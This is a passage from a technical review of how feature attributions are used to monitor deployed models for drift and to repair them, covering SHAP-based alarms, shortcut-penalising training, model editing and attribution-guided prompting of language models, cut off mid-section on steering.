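Vishnampet and colleagues tested the method on 11 cases, most of them simulated. The top 30 features in its rankings included 15 of the 22 corrupted ones (68%), with at least one in every case. For comparison, they ranked features by the change in their correlation with the prediction. This simpler method could handle only ten of the cases, where it found 7 of 20 corrupted features (35%) and none in half the cases. The attribution method tended to miss features that had mattered little before the fault if more important ones failed at the same time. No case had more than four corrupted features, so at least 26 of the 30 features listed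 for the expert were uncorrupted.

In one case, a fault enlarged the values behind two features about 30,000-fold and lowered the average prediction by 8.8%. These features had little importance before the fault, but once it occurred they ranked first and second. The engineers added a normalisation step to make the model less sensitive to such values.

Running the calculation continuously to detect problems produced many false alarms, because corrupted features were hard to distinguish from other changes in the data, such as changes in how features relate to users' responses. The method was more useful for finding the cause after a different alarm had detected a problem.

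### Comparing whole sets of explanations

Rankings and averages discard much of the information in the attributions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) use more of it in *Explanation Shift* by training a second classifier to distinguish the SHAP values of new cases from those of old ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the explanations have not detectably changed. If it does better, the features it relies on show where the model's behaviour differs.

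The method can detect changes that don't show up in the distribution of any single feature. In one simulation, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while the distribution of each stayed the same. Tests on the individual features detected no change, but the SHAP values changed clearly because the model's output depended on the product of the two features.

In a similar simulation, Mougan and colleagues increased the correlation gradually and checked how closely each alarm followed it. In a second experiment, they trained an income model on White people in American census data and then added a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each alarm's score and the true size of the change.

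| What the alarm compares | Changing correlation | Unseen group, boosted trees | Unseen group, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, by a second classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SHAP rankings, by nDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The second classifier clearly beats Amazon's ranking rule, but comparing the predictions alone works almost as well. For the unseen group, a simple check of the inputs is just as good. The main advantage of SHAP values is that they can show which feature contributed to a change. When Mougan and colleagues applied a model trained on 2014 data from California to 2018 data from other places, the explanations changed most for Puerto Rico, and place of birth contributed most to the difference.

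### Estimating the loss with borrowed labels

None of these comparisons shows whether the model has become less accurate. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) estimates this by pairing new cases with old ones and assuming that each new case has the same label as its old partner. It chooses the pairs with optimal transport, a technique that minimizes the total difference between partners.

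Shapley's rule divides the estimated change in loss among the features. The value of a group S is the loss when the features in S have their new values and the others keep the partner's old values. Suppose the example classifier receives a new patient with a fever and a tag, paired with an old patient who was healthy and had a fever but no tag. Adding the tag raises the squared loss from 0.04 to 0.49, so the tag gets the whole increase of 0.45. But if the new patient is ill, the healthy label borrowed from the partner is wrong. The tag then actually reduced the loss from 0.64 to 0.09, even though the method attributes an increase to it.

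Decker and colleagues prove that the estimated average loss is off by at most 2ε if the pairing reproduces the real change in the data, the label probabilities of partners differ by at most ε, and the loss never exceeds 1. Unlike an outbreak of disease, dirt on a camera lens might meet these conditions, because it changes the picture but not the object in it.

They tested the method on four sets of images altered with fog, specks, changes in brightness and similar defects. The borrowed labels were correct more than 85% of the time. When they restored parts of an image, the attributions correlated with the resulting change in loss, with averages from 0.25 to 0.82 depending on the images and the defect. Comparing ordinary attributions before and after the change, as most monitoring alarms do, gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.32.

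Results were much weaker for tabular data. The researchers blanked out 25% of the values in one column and checked whether the column's attribution matched the true change in loss. In seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, the correlation was 0.12 or less. The method still did better than the simpler alternatives, but it would be a poor guide for a repair program.

Even with images, finding the harmful pixels did not always lead to a repair. Decker and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels with the highest attributions from each image and retrained the model. After this, 20% of the loss in performance remained on pictures of clothing, compared with 96% on chest X-rays.

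### Explaining a change in the average prediction

A bank may notice that its model has started approving more loans and want to know why. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes such a change to shifts in the make-up of the applicants, grouped by the branches of a decision tree.

Suppose a tree predicts 0.2 for unemployed applicants, 0.5 for employed applicants with a low income and 0.9 for employed applicants with a high income. Last year, 60% of applicants were employed, and half of those had a high income. This year, 80% are employed, but only a quarter of those have a high income. ShapShift calculates the average prediction for every mixture of old and new proportions:

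| Share employed | Share of employed with a high income | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.50 |
| New | Old | 0.60 |
| Old | New | 0.44 |
| New | New | 0.52 |

Averaged over both orders, the rise in employment contributes +0.09 and the fall in high incomes contributes −0.07. These effects nearly cancel, so the overall change is only 0.02.

A model made of many trees, or a neural network, does not follow the branches of any single tree. For these models, ShapShift uses one tree to explain the change and adds a term for the part that tree leaves unexplained. If the model is made of many trees, ShapShift picks the one that leaves the least unexplained, and if it is a neural network, ShapShift grows a new tree to approximate it.

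Bewley and colleagues tested this on 250 changes between American states and years in census data. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. For neural networks, they also adjusted the data to reproduce each change in proportions separately. The resulting effects on the average prediction had a median correlation of 0.998 with the attributions. Two methods based on optimal transport scored 0.875 and 0.755, but the comparison is not exact because the researchers tested those methods by moving individual cases instead of changing the proportions.

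ShapShift does not need labels, but it does not detect errors. For example, a higher approval rate may be correct if more applicants have jobs.

### What goes unnoticed without labels

Some failures don't change the attributions of a model's output. Suppose most patients with a fever begin to have a different illness, while the mix of shadows, fevers and tags stays the same. The example classifier would make more mistakes, but its scores and attributions would look the same as before. Mougan and colleagues note that detecting this kind of change requires labels.

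A feature the model ignores can cause the same problem. In an example from Taly and Sato, the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model just outputs the first input. If the second input is always 0 in training and always 1 after deployment, the model goes from always right to always wrong, but its attributions do not change. Monitoring the inputs would detect this failure.

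Attributions can also change while accuracy stays the same. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly adds two numbers. In training, the first number is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 1 and 2. If the two ranges are later swapped, both features' attributions change, but the model's answers are all still correct.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found missed alarms in more realistic tests. They added noise to data about criminal reoffending, credit and other subjects, and compared TreeSHAP's feature rankings before and after. The rankings could stay stable even as the models became unreliable and wrongly flagged more people in protected groups. An average over everyone can hide a problem that affects one group. In the reoffending data, a separate test on the age column also missed a subtle change that increased false positives.

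Zafar and colleagues recommend an audit if any of several checks fails. These cover the most important features and their order, the joint distribution of the inputs, and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. Combining them should catch more failures than attributions alone, but each added check can also raise false alarms. The accuracy estimate works only if the model's probabilities are realistic. Zafar and colleagues left LIME out of the tests because of its random sampling.

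### From an alarm to a repair

People chose the repairs in the Google and Meta cases, and AWS also sends its alerts to operators. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of an upstream service that stops converting a category into the columns the model expects. An operator who recognises the problem might reverse the latest software update, which would be quicker than retraining the model.

Vishnampet and colleagues suggest that a program could do this step by fixing any feature whose importance changes by more than a set amount. In practice, they keep experts involved to catch false positives. *DriftGuard* (2026) also uses changes in SHAP values to guide the choice of remedy for supply-chain forecasts.

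A fixed retraining rule is easier to automate. Nigenda and colleagues simulated a model that gradually became outdated, and compared retraining it at regular intervals with retraining it in response to its error. Retraining in response to error led to clearly lower error for the same number of retrainings. But this rule used measured error, which requires labels, rather than attributions. Retraining was also the only repair available.

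The hospital's two natural faults needed different repairs, although each appeared as a feature that increased the loss. Retraining on recent cases could have taught the model that the heart procedure had become faster. Restoring the broken link in the records was the better repair for the blank anaesthesia field, because a model retrained on the faulty data might have learned to ignore a useful feature.

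## Does acting on an attribution remove the error?

Researchers have also used attributions directly in the repair, rather than leaving the repair to an engineer. Some penalise a model during training for relying on certain features, some turn corrected explanations into new training examples, and some edit the layer that an attribution ranks highest. These repairs often reduce the error, but few of the experiments compare them with the same repair applied to a target the attribution did not select.

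### Penalising a feature during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training loss. The developer supplies a mask A, which is 1 for each feature that should not matter in a training example and 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ Σ ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here x_nd is feature d of example n, ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k, and θ is the vector of weights. The middle term uses the gradient as the attribution and squares it, so relying on a masked feature raises the loss whether the gradient is positive or negative. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

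In the example classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the tag is 0.3 + 0.2·fever. For a patient with a fever, the gradient is 0.5, so penalizing its square would add 0.25λ₁ to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking both weights to zero. It could also change the joint weight from 0.2 to −0.3, which would cancel the tag's effect in patients with a fever but leave it at 0.3 in everyone else. The masked examples therefore need to include patients with and without a fever.

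Training has to recompute the attributions at every step, so Ross and colleagues used gradients. Explaining one small image took them 0.000045 seconds with gradients and 1.54 seconds with LIME.

They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network, trained without the penalty, scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When a mask applied the penalty to the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level the same network reached on normal digits. They did not test a network penalised for using a random part of the image. This control would have been useful because penalising every gradient can also make a model generalise better.

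The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to set. If it is far too high, the network doesn't learn from the labels and its predictions are no better than guesses. Developers normally choose such a setting by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, the most accurate model may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the penalty is about as large as the prediction error.

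The developer decides what is irrelevant by drawing the mask, and the attribution only turns that decision into something training can minimise.

### A more robust penalty

A model can still rely on a feature when its gradient with respect to that feature is small at the training examples. Suppose the brightness t of the metal tag contributes 0.5·(3t² − 2t³) to a network's score. The slope is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. If the training data contains only those two values, the gradient penalty is zero, yet adding the tag still raises the score by 0.5.

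Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the example instead:

prediction error + λ · max ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

The mask m limits both the change ξ and the gradient to the irrelevant features. For the tag, the search would find a slope of 0.75 halfway between the two training values. If the slope never exceeds δ within a distance ε, changing the irrelevant features by ε can change the output by at most δ·ε.

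Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. Rand-R⁴ tries random changes and keeps the worst one, while Adv-R⁴ uses gradients to search for a bad change. Both can miss the maximum. Cert-R⁴ tracks the range of values each layer could take and calculates an upper limit, which overestimates the maximum.

The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on the group of test cases where it did worst. The "earlier robust method" combines the 2017 penalty with a limit on how much the output can change when the masked features change.

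| Dataset | No penalty | 2017 penalty | Earlier robust method | Rand-R⁴ | Adv-R⁴ | Cert-R⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, planted square | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images, planted square | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews, planted cue | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Skin lesions, natural shortcut | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
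| Plants, natural shortcut | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

One of the new versions performed best on each dataset, but it was not always the same one. Adv-R⁴ did worse than the earlier robust method on skin lesions, as did Rand-R⁴ on plants. A developer who had to pick a version in advance might therefore see a smaller gain. Some results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for Rand-R⁴ on plants.

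Ghitu and colleagues also found that, on skin lesions, the 2017 penalty lowered average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%, apparently because the network became less sensitive to relevant features too. Rand-R⁴ raised it to 87.3%. All the penalties used the same masks, so the comparison covers only how the penalties were applied, not how their targets were chosen. Masks for a fifth of the training examples were enough to suppress the shortcuts, and the quality of the masks mattered more than their number.

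### Correcting an explanation

These penalties can only push an attribution towards zero. That works for a feature the classifier should ignore, such as a metal tag, but not for one the example classifier used too little, such as the shadow. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes a method that lets an expert replace an attribution with any value and then converts the correction into a training example.

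The simplest version uses occlusion, which measures the contribution of feature k as the change in output when its value xₖ replaces a baseline value bₖ. If the right output for an input is y and the feature should contribute R*, then the right output with the feature set to bₖ is y − R*. The program adds the input with this substitution to the training data and labels it y − R*.

For a linear model, the original and altered inputs give two equations:

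y = Σ wᵢxᵢ + w₀

y − R* = Σ_{i≠k} wᵢxᵢ + wₖbₖ + w₀

Subtracting one from the other cancels every other feature and leaves R* = wₖ(xₖ − bₖ), so the correction determines the weight wₖ. Suppose a linear classifier gives the shadow a weight of 0.3 and an expert says it should add 0.6 to one patient's score. If the shadow has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, its weight must become 0.6, and the new weight applies to every patient. Correcting all the attributions for one patient can fix the whole model if every feature differs from its baseline and retraining fits the new examples exactly.

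CAIPI, an older method, only lets an expert mark a feature as irrelevant, which amounts to setting R* to zero. If the feature should have some weight, this moves its weight in the wrong direction.

The argument fails for non-linear models because a feature's effect can differ from one input to the next. An occlusion correction is still a valid training example, but it fixes the output for only one altered input. How much it changes the outputs for other inputs depends on the model and the rest of the training data.

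Corrected SHAP values can produce wrong training examples, because a SHAP value is an average and does not determine the output for any particular group of features. Michiels and colleagues estimate that output by assuming that a feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are present. Suppose the example classifier, with its interaction between fever and tag, were the correct model. For the patient who scores 0.7, the correct SHAP values are 0.2 for the fever and 0.4 for the tag. The method would then train a new model to score this patient 0.5 without the fever and 0.3 without the tag, but the correct scores are 0.4 and 0.2.

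In their experiments, full corrections improved sample efficiency by more than 50%, including for boosted trees, which are non-linear. The competing methods received the same number of training examples through repetition, so the gain did not come from a larger dataset. But most of the "experts" were programs with access to a correct model. For the boosted trees, the expert was another set of trees trained on all the data, and anyone who had that model could use it directly instead of using it to correct another one.

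### Loops without a person

Ross and colleagues also tried their penalty without a human-supplied mask. They trained a network, masked every feature whose gradient was at least 67% of the largest, and trained a new network with a penalty on those features. Repeating this produces a series of models that rely on different features. On the digits with grey squares, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, although some later networks began to use the squares again. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable.

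The procedure finds alternatives but does not identify which is right. If the first network had relied on the digit, the second might have learned the square. Ross and colleagues leave the choice to an expert. A program making that choice would need labelled data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, assign this judgement to another network. They train a network on small photographs, explain its outputs with LIME and look for three signs that a feature is spurious:

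- LIME gives it a high score, but a well-trained reference network does not treat it as important.
- The output is very sensitive to it, again without support from the reference network.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

The program blanks out the flagged features, penalises their gradients and trains on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to cause errors. It then computes new attributions and repeats the process.

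The loop relies mostly on the reference network, a ResNet-50, to distinguish right features from wrong ones. If both networks had learned from the same two hospitals' X-rays, both would probably use the metal tag, and the loop would accept it. If the reference network had not learned a useful feature, the loop might remove it. The published formula for combining the three signs leaves out the reference network. Applied as written, it would flag any feature with a high LIME score, including the wheels of a car.

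On the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 72.6% against a one-step attack and from 44.1% to 71.4% against a stronger attack with several steps. But adversarial training is a standard defence against such attacks, and Wang and colleagues compare their refined network only with the unrefined one. The contribution of LIME is unknown because they test neither adversarial training alone nor a version that masks random features. They describe the loss of accuracy on unaltered images as minimal but give no figures. Unexpectedly, under the one-step attack, the refined network also scored higher on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs (87.2% on average) than on normal ones.

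### Attributions as a training signal

A program can also train a model to match a set of attributions. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) does this with a small language model that sorts customer requests by purpose. The loss is

prediction error + β ‖ target attributions − model's attributions ‖²

The model's own attributions come from integrated gradients. In one version, the targets are LIME scores computed from a larger language model, so nobody has to mark the important words by hand.

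LIME tends to highlight words that fit the label, and similar labels often share such words. For a request to set an alarm, it might highlight "set" and "alarm". A request to check an alarm can contain the same words, and the only difference is the word "check". In a collection of banking requests with 77 labels, most of the ordinary model's errors involved labels whose top LIME words overlapped heavily. The paper concludes that training on LIME scores alone may worsen the confusion between similar labels.

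That conclusion is an inference from the shared words, since the paper does not count how often similar labels were confused after training on LIME scores. Overall accuracy on the banking requests rose:

| Target attributions | Accuracy, five examples per label | Accuracy, all training data | Accuracy on misleading requests, all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 92.6% | 70.3% |
| LIME, from the larger model | 78.5% | 92.8% | 75.9% |
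| Integrated gradients, from the small model | 79.1% | 93.0% | 77.9% |
| Class-aware, from the larger model | 78.8% | 93.4% | 78.2% |
| All three combined | 78.6% | 93.5% | 85.0% |

The class-aware method gives the larger model the list of possible labels before it masks any words, which should draw attention to words like "check". The misleading requests contain keywords from a similar label. The researchers used the class-aware method to choose those keywords, so this test may favour models trained with it.

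The integrated-gradients row is the most relevant to self-correction, because its targets came from an earlier version of the small model trained on the same data. Matching them helped slightly more than matching LIME scores from the larger model. Since the earlier version had no extra information about which words were legitimate, the benefit may come from more stable training rather than from correcting the model's reliance on the wrong words. Training on randomly shuffled word scores would test this explanation, but the paper does not include that control.

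### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Retraining changes many weights. If an attribution could locate the part of a model responsible for an error, a program might need to edit only that part. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

To locate a fact such as "Paris is located in France", they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which made the model less likely to output "France". They then restored the original states of five neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. If most of it did, those layers presumably carry the fact.

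They edited each fact separately at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes one layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer. They measured success by

(new probability of the chosen answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, success was slightly lower for facts with a larger tracing effect (correlation −0.13).

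Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening a correct answer. Across these tests, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

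They also checked whether an edit carried over to rephrased prompts and whether it damaged related facts. For example, after an edit to the location of Paris, the model should still place Marseille in France. Tracing was no better at predicting these outcomes.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows which internal states carry a fact during one run, while editing depends on where a change in the weights can override that fact. Changes to many layers may be able to override it, including layers that do not normally store it. In the main experiment, they replaced true answers with false ones, which is the opposite of a repair, but strengthening a correct answer gave a similar result. All the prompts were short factual statements, so the results might differ for longer chains of reasoning.

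### Letting an attribution choose the layer

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, report better results with image classifiers. Their method needs a faulty image x̃, such as one with a logo that triggers a wrong answer, and a clean copy x without the logo. For each unit i in a layer, with activation hᵢ, they compute

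Mᵢ = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x̃)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hᵢ dα

These are integrated gradients with the faulty image as the baseline. Within any layer, the values sum to the same difference in output, so the sums cannot show which layer to edit. Yang and colleagues therefore rank the layers by

‖ M (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ‖

where k is the layer's input for the faulty image and C describes how the layer's inputs vary together. The same quantity, C⁻¹k, appears in the edit:

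new weights = old weights + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The program chooses Λ so that the faulty image produces the same activity in the layer as the clean one. Multiplying by C⁻¹ limits the effect on other inputs. The program repeats the ranking and editing until the two images produce nearly the same output, or until accuracy on other images falls by a set amount.

In one test, the researchers trained networks to give a particular wrong answer whenever a logo appeared. The table shows how often the logo still triggered that answer after each repair, followed by the network's overall accuracy.

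| Repair | Clean copies used | CIFAR-10: logo works / accuracy | ImageNet: logo works / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9% / 93.7% | 87.2% / 69.1% |
| Retrain the last convolutional layer | 20 | 13.2% / 91.6% | 21.9% / 68.4% |
| Edit the final layer | 1 | 2.6% / 92.9% | 3.0% / 67.9% |
| Edit the layers chosen by attribution | 1 | 1.3% / 93.7% | 1.6% / 66.8% |
| Edit the layers chosen by attribution | 20 | 0.3% / 93.6% | 0.1% / 68.8% |

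Most of the improvement came from the edit and only a little from the choice of layer. With one clean copy on ImageNet, choosing the layer lowered accuracy by about one point compared with always editing the final layer. The choice mattered more with a different logo, which still worked on 15.2% of ImageNet images after an edit to the final layer and on 6.2% after edits to the chosen layers.

The method also helped with a shortcut that occurred naturally in a collection of skin photographs, where coloured patches appeared only next to harmless lesions. Networks were 26 points more accurate on images with patches than on those without. Editing the final layer reduced the gap to 4.5 points and editing the chosen layers reduced it to 1.5, with overall accuracy slightly above its original 79%.

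The control always edited the final layer rather than a random one, and the final layer may not be the best fixed choice. In a separate check, Yang and colleagues edited every candidate layer in turn. The top-ranked layer was the best one to edit in 9 of 12 networks. Random guessing would rarely do so well with 8 to 16 layers to choose from, but 12 networks is a small sample.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues because the methods, tasks and checks for side effects differed. Causal tracing is used to find the states that carry a fact, whereas the ranking used by Yang and colleagues estimates the effect of the edit itself. GPT-J had to learn a new answer, while the image classifiers already handled clean images correctly and only had to treat the faulty ones the same way. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while an edit damages a few related cases, such as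 Marseille.

To make the clean copy, a person or system needs some idea of what is wrong with the image. For the skin photographs, people covered the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. A system could automate this if it had a good detector of suspicious objects. Such a detector would not help with the ill patient whose shadow the example classifier gave too little weight, because that image contains nothing to remove.

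### Retraining on repaired examples

A program can also generate the cases on which a model fails and retrain on them with corrected labels. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, do this with a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces:

1. An image generator produces a face. It has 9,088 internal settings, called channels, many of which control a single visible trait, such as the glasses or the height of the eyebrows.
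2. Gradients show which channels the classifier's score is most sensitive to.
3. The program changes those channels one at a time and keeps the changes that lower the classifier's confidence by more than 40%.
4. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, compares each pair of faces and judges whether the change involves glasses.
5. If the change is irrelevant, the new image keeps its old label. If it is relevant, the vision-language model assigns a new one.

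Finding the sensitive channels took about 5.5 seconds with gradients and 140 seconds when the program changed each channel separately. For a standard network, 65% of the frequently influential channels were relevant to glasses. The others affected traits such as eyebrows and clothing.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the network's last layer on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated ones. Accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on the original test photographs stayed at 99.7%. The classifier recognises 40 facial attributes, but they report these results only for glasses.

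The study did not compare this method with retraining on randomly altered faces, so some of the gain may come from training on generated images in general, regardless of which channels the gradients selected. The vision-language model also helped label both the retraining and test images, so a perfect score partly measures agreement with that model. If it consistently mistook heavy eyebrows for glasses, retraining could teach the classifier the same mistake, and the test would count it as correct.

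## Language models that are shown their own attributions

Most of the repairs described so far changed a model's weights. With a language model, a program can instead write an attribution into the prompt as text, or use it to alter the model's internal states while it answers. Some researchers have used these methods to reduce wrong answers. Others have used them to improve the model's explanations without changing its answers, which is easy to mistake for self-correction.

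### Key words in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few solved examples placed before the question. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, added a sentence to each example that named the most important words. Their method, AMPLIFY, has four steps:

1. Choose a small language model as a stand-in, because computing gradients for a very large model is expensive and many companies don't give users access to them. The main experiments used GPT-2, with about 125 million weights, after further training on each task.
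2. Collect labelled questions that the large model gets wrong. Rank them by the small model's probability for its wrong label minus its probability for the right one.
3. Attribute the small model's score for the right label to the words of each top-ranked question, and keep the five words with the highest scores.
4. Put these questions in the prompt, each followed by a sentence calling the five words important clues, and then by the right label. Add the new question at the end.

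Across seven tasks, such as recognising sarcasm and judging what caused an event, AMPLIFY raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 60.8% to 72.7%. Giving the model examples with human-written reasoning instead raised it to 62.9%.

Much of the gain seems to come from the choice of examples. GPT-3.5 averaged 62.0% with randomly chosen examples that still had their key words, only 1.2 points more than with ordinary examples, while choosing the examples with the lowest scores in step 2 gave 69.8%. Random examples from the same pool should normally do about as well as those with the lowest and highest scores, so the random examples may have come from a different pool, or the results may vary a lot between draws. Some test sets were also small. The sarcasm results fit a test of 36 questions, in which case the rise from 75.0% to 91.6% is six more right answers.

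The main experiments had no control that kept the selected examples but replaced their key words with random ones, so they do not show how much the attributions contributed. The attributions also came from GPT-2, so the large model was never given an explanation of its own output.

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) computed attributions directly on the language model instead of a stand-in, which was possible because the models were small, with at most 7 billion weights. It applied KernelSHAP or DeepLift to the model's score for the right answer and put the words with the highest attributions in the prompt. In two other versions, the model itself listed the most important words or wrote a short explanation of the right answer.

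On average across five datasets and two ways of choosing examples, Mistral-7B answered about 54% of questions correctly with ordinary examples, 61% with DeepLift's key words and 65% with its own written explanations. Gemma-2B, a smaller model, gained almost nothing on average.

Bhan and colleagues also tested random key words, in a separate set of ten runs with Mistral-7B:

| Source of the key words | Average accuracy |
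|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 57.5% |
| DeepLift | 57.7% |
| The model's own list | 57.6% |
| Random words | 54.6% |

Choosing relevant words therefore raised accuracy by about three points, and computing those words worked no better than asking the model for them. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the small differences among the first three rows mean little.

Both versions of AMPLIFY need the right answers to the example questions. They can make errors on later questions less likely, but they do not trace or revise an error in the model's current answer.

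### Asking a model what influenced it

A language model can also explain its answer in words. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested such explanations by inserting an adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes, the inserted word must have influenced it, so they call an explanation of the new answer unfaithful if it leaves the word out.

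For example, suppose a model agrees that "a man is resting" follows from a sentence, but not that "a tall man is resting" does. If its explanation for the second answer doesn't mention the man's height, it fails the test. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters failed 54.8% of the time, averaged over three sets of reasoning questions.

Wang and Atanasova then gave each model feedback and had it rewrite the explanation three times. In their method, SR-NLE, the feedback is either the model's own critique or a list of the five most important words in the question. The model can produce the list itself, or a program can compute it from integrated gradients or from attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others.

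| Feedback | Explanations that omit the inserted word |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| None, but choosing the most typical of 20 explanations | 49.7% |
| The model's own critique | 47.6% |
| Five words named by the model | 37.2% |
| Five words from integrated gradients | 36.3% |
| Five words from attention weights | 36.0% |

A model's free-form explanation often leaves out a word that changed its answer. But when a program asks the model to score the input words, the resulting list is almost as useful as a computed one. Asking also takes much less computation and works without access to gradients. The result does not show that the two lists contain the same words or that either is complete.

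The test also favours word lists. It only checks whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so a model can pass by repeating all five words, even if it misdescribes their role. The computed lists use only the size of each attribution, not its sign, so they do not show whether a word supported or opposed the answer. The main results include no comparison with five random words, which would sometimes include the inserted word by chance. Longer explanations were also less likely to omit the inserted word, but length cannot explain all of the improvement, because the critiques led to the longest explanations and the smallest improvement.

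SR-NLE does not change the model's answer. If the answer is wrong, the method can at best give a more accurate account of how the model reached it. A second program could search that account for a bad reason, but Wang and Atanasova did not test this.

### Feedback on a failed edit

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compares several kinds of feedback on a task where success is easy to check. A language model has to edit a text so that a separate classifier gives it a different label, while changing as little as possible, for example by turning a positive film review into a negative one. In the paper's method, iFlip, a program runs the classifier on each edit. If the label has not changed, the program sends the edit back to the model with feedback, and it stops at the first success.

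The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that mattered most to the classifier, or the language model's own critique of its edit. The table shows how often OLMo2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, succeeded. In the sentence-pair task, the label describes how the two sentences relate.

| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs, editing the first | Sentence pairs, editing the second |
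|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Most important words, SHAP | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Least important words, SHAP | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% |
| Most important words, LIME | 96.8% | 73.0% | 55.8% | 73.6% |
| Classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Model's own critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

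Averaged over the four columns, this model succeeded in 80.0% of cases when given random words, 77.9% with SHAP's top words, and 74.8% with either LIME's top words or no feedback. The content of the attributions therefore gave it no clear advantage. Being told to concentrate on a few words, whichever they were, may have encouraged it to try something different.

With larger models, critiques did better on the hardest task. When Qwen3-32B edited the second sentence of a pair, it succeeded in 75.4% of cases with its own critiques, 58.6% with SHAP and 57.0% with LIME. Across all experiments, Wang and colleagues found that critiques were generally the best single kind of feedback, followed by confidence, and that attributions did poorly. They suggest that language models often rewrite whole sentences instead of focusing on the listed words.

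Their training results are more favourable to attribution. They added the edited texts to a classifier's training data and tested it on ordinary film reviews and on reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the opinion. SHAP-guided edits raised accuracy from 77.9% to 91.3% on the ordinary reviews and from 50.1% to 90.3% on the rewritten ones. Critique-guided edits raised them to 90.7% and 72.0%. But on the sentence-pair task, SHAP-guided edits to the first sentence of each pair lowered accuracy from 40.9% to 37.4%. The training results also lack a random-word control.

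This retraining removed errors made by the classifier, not by the language model that received the feedback. The editing loop also had a reliable test of success. When Wang and colleagues let it continue after a success, later edits sometimes reversed the label change. A language model answering a question usually has no such test, so it could similarly discard a correct answer.

### Steering by attribution

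Steering changes a model's internal states while it writes, without changing its weights. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use attributions to choose the direction of the change. They start with 50 questions, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, and attribute the difference

f(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(dispreferred answer | x)

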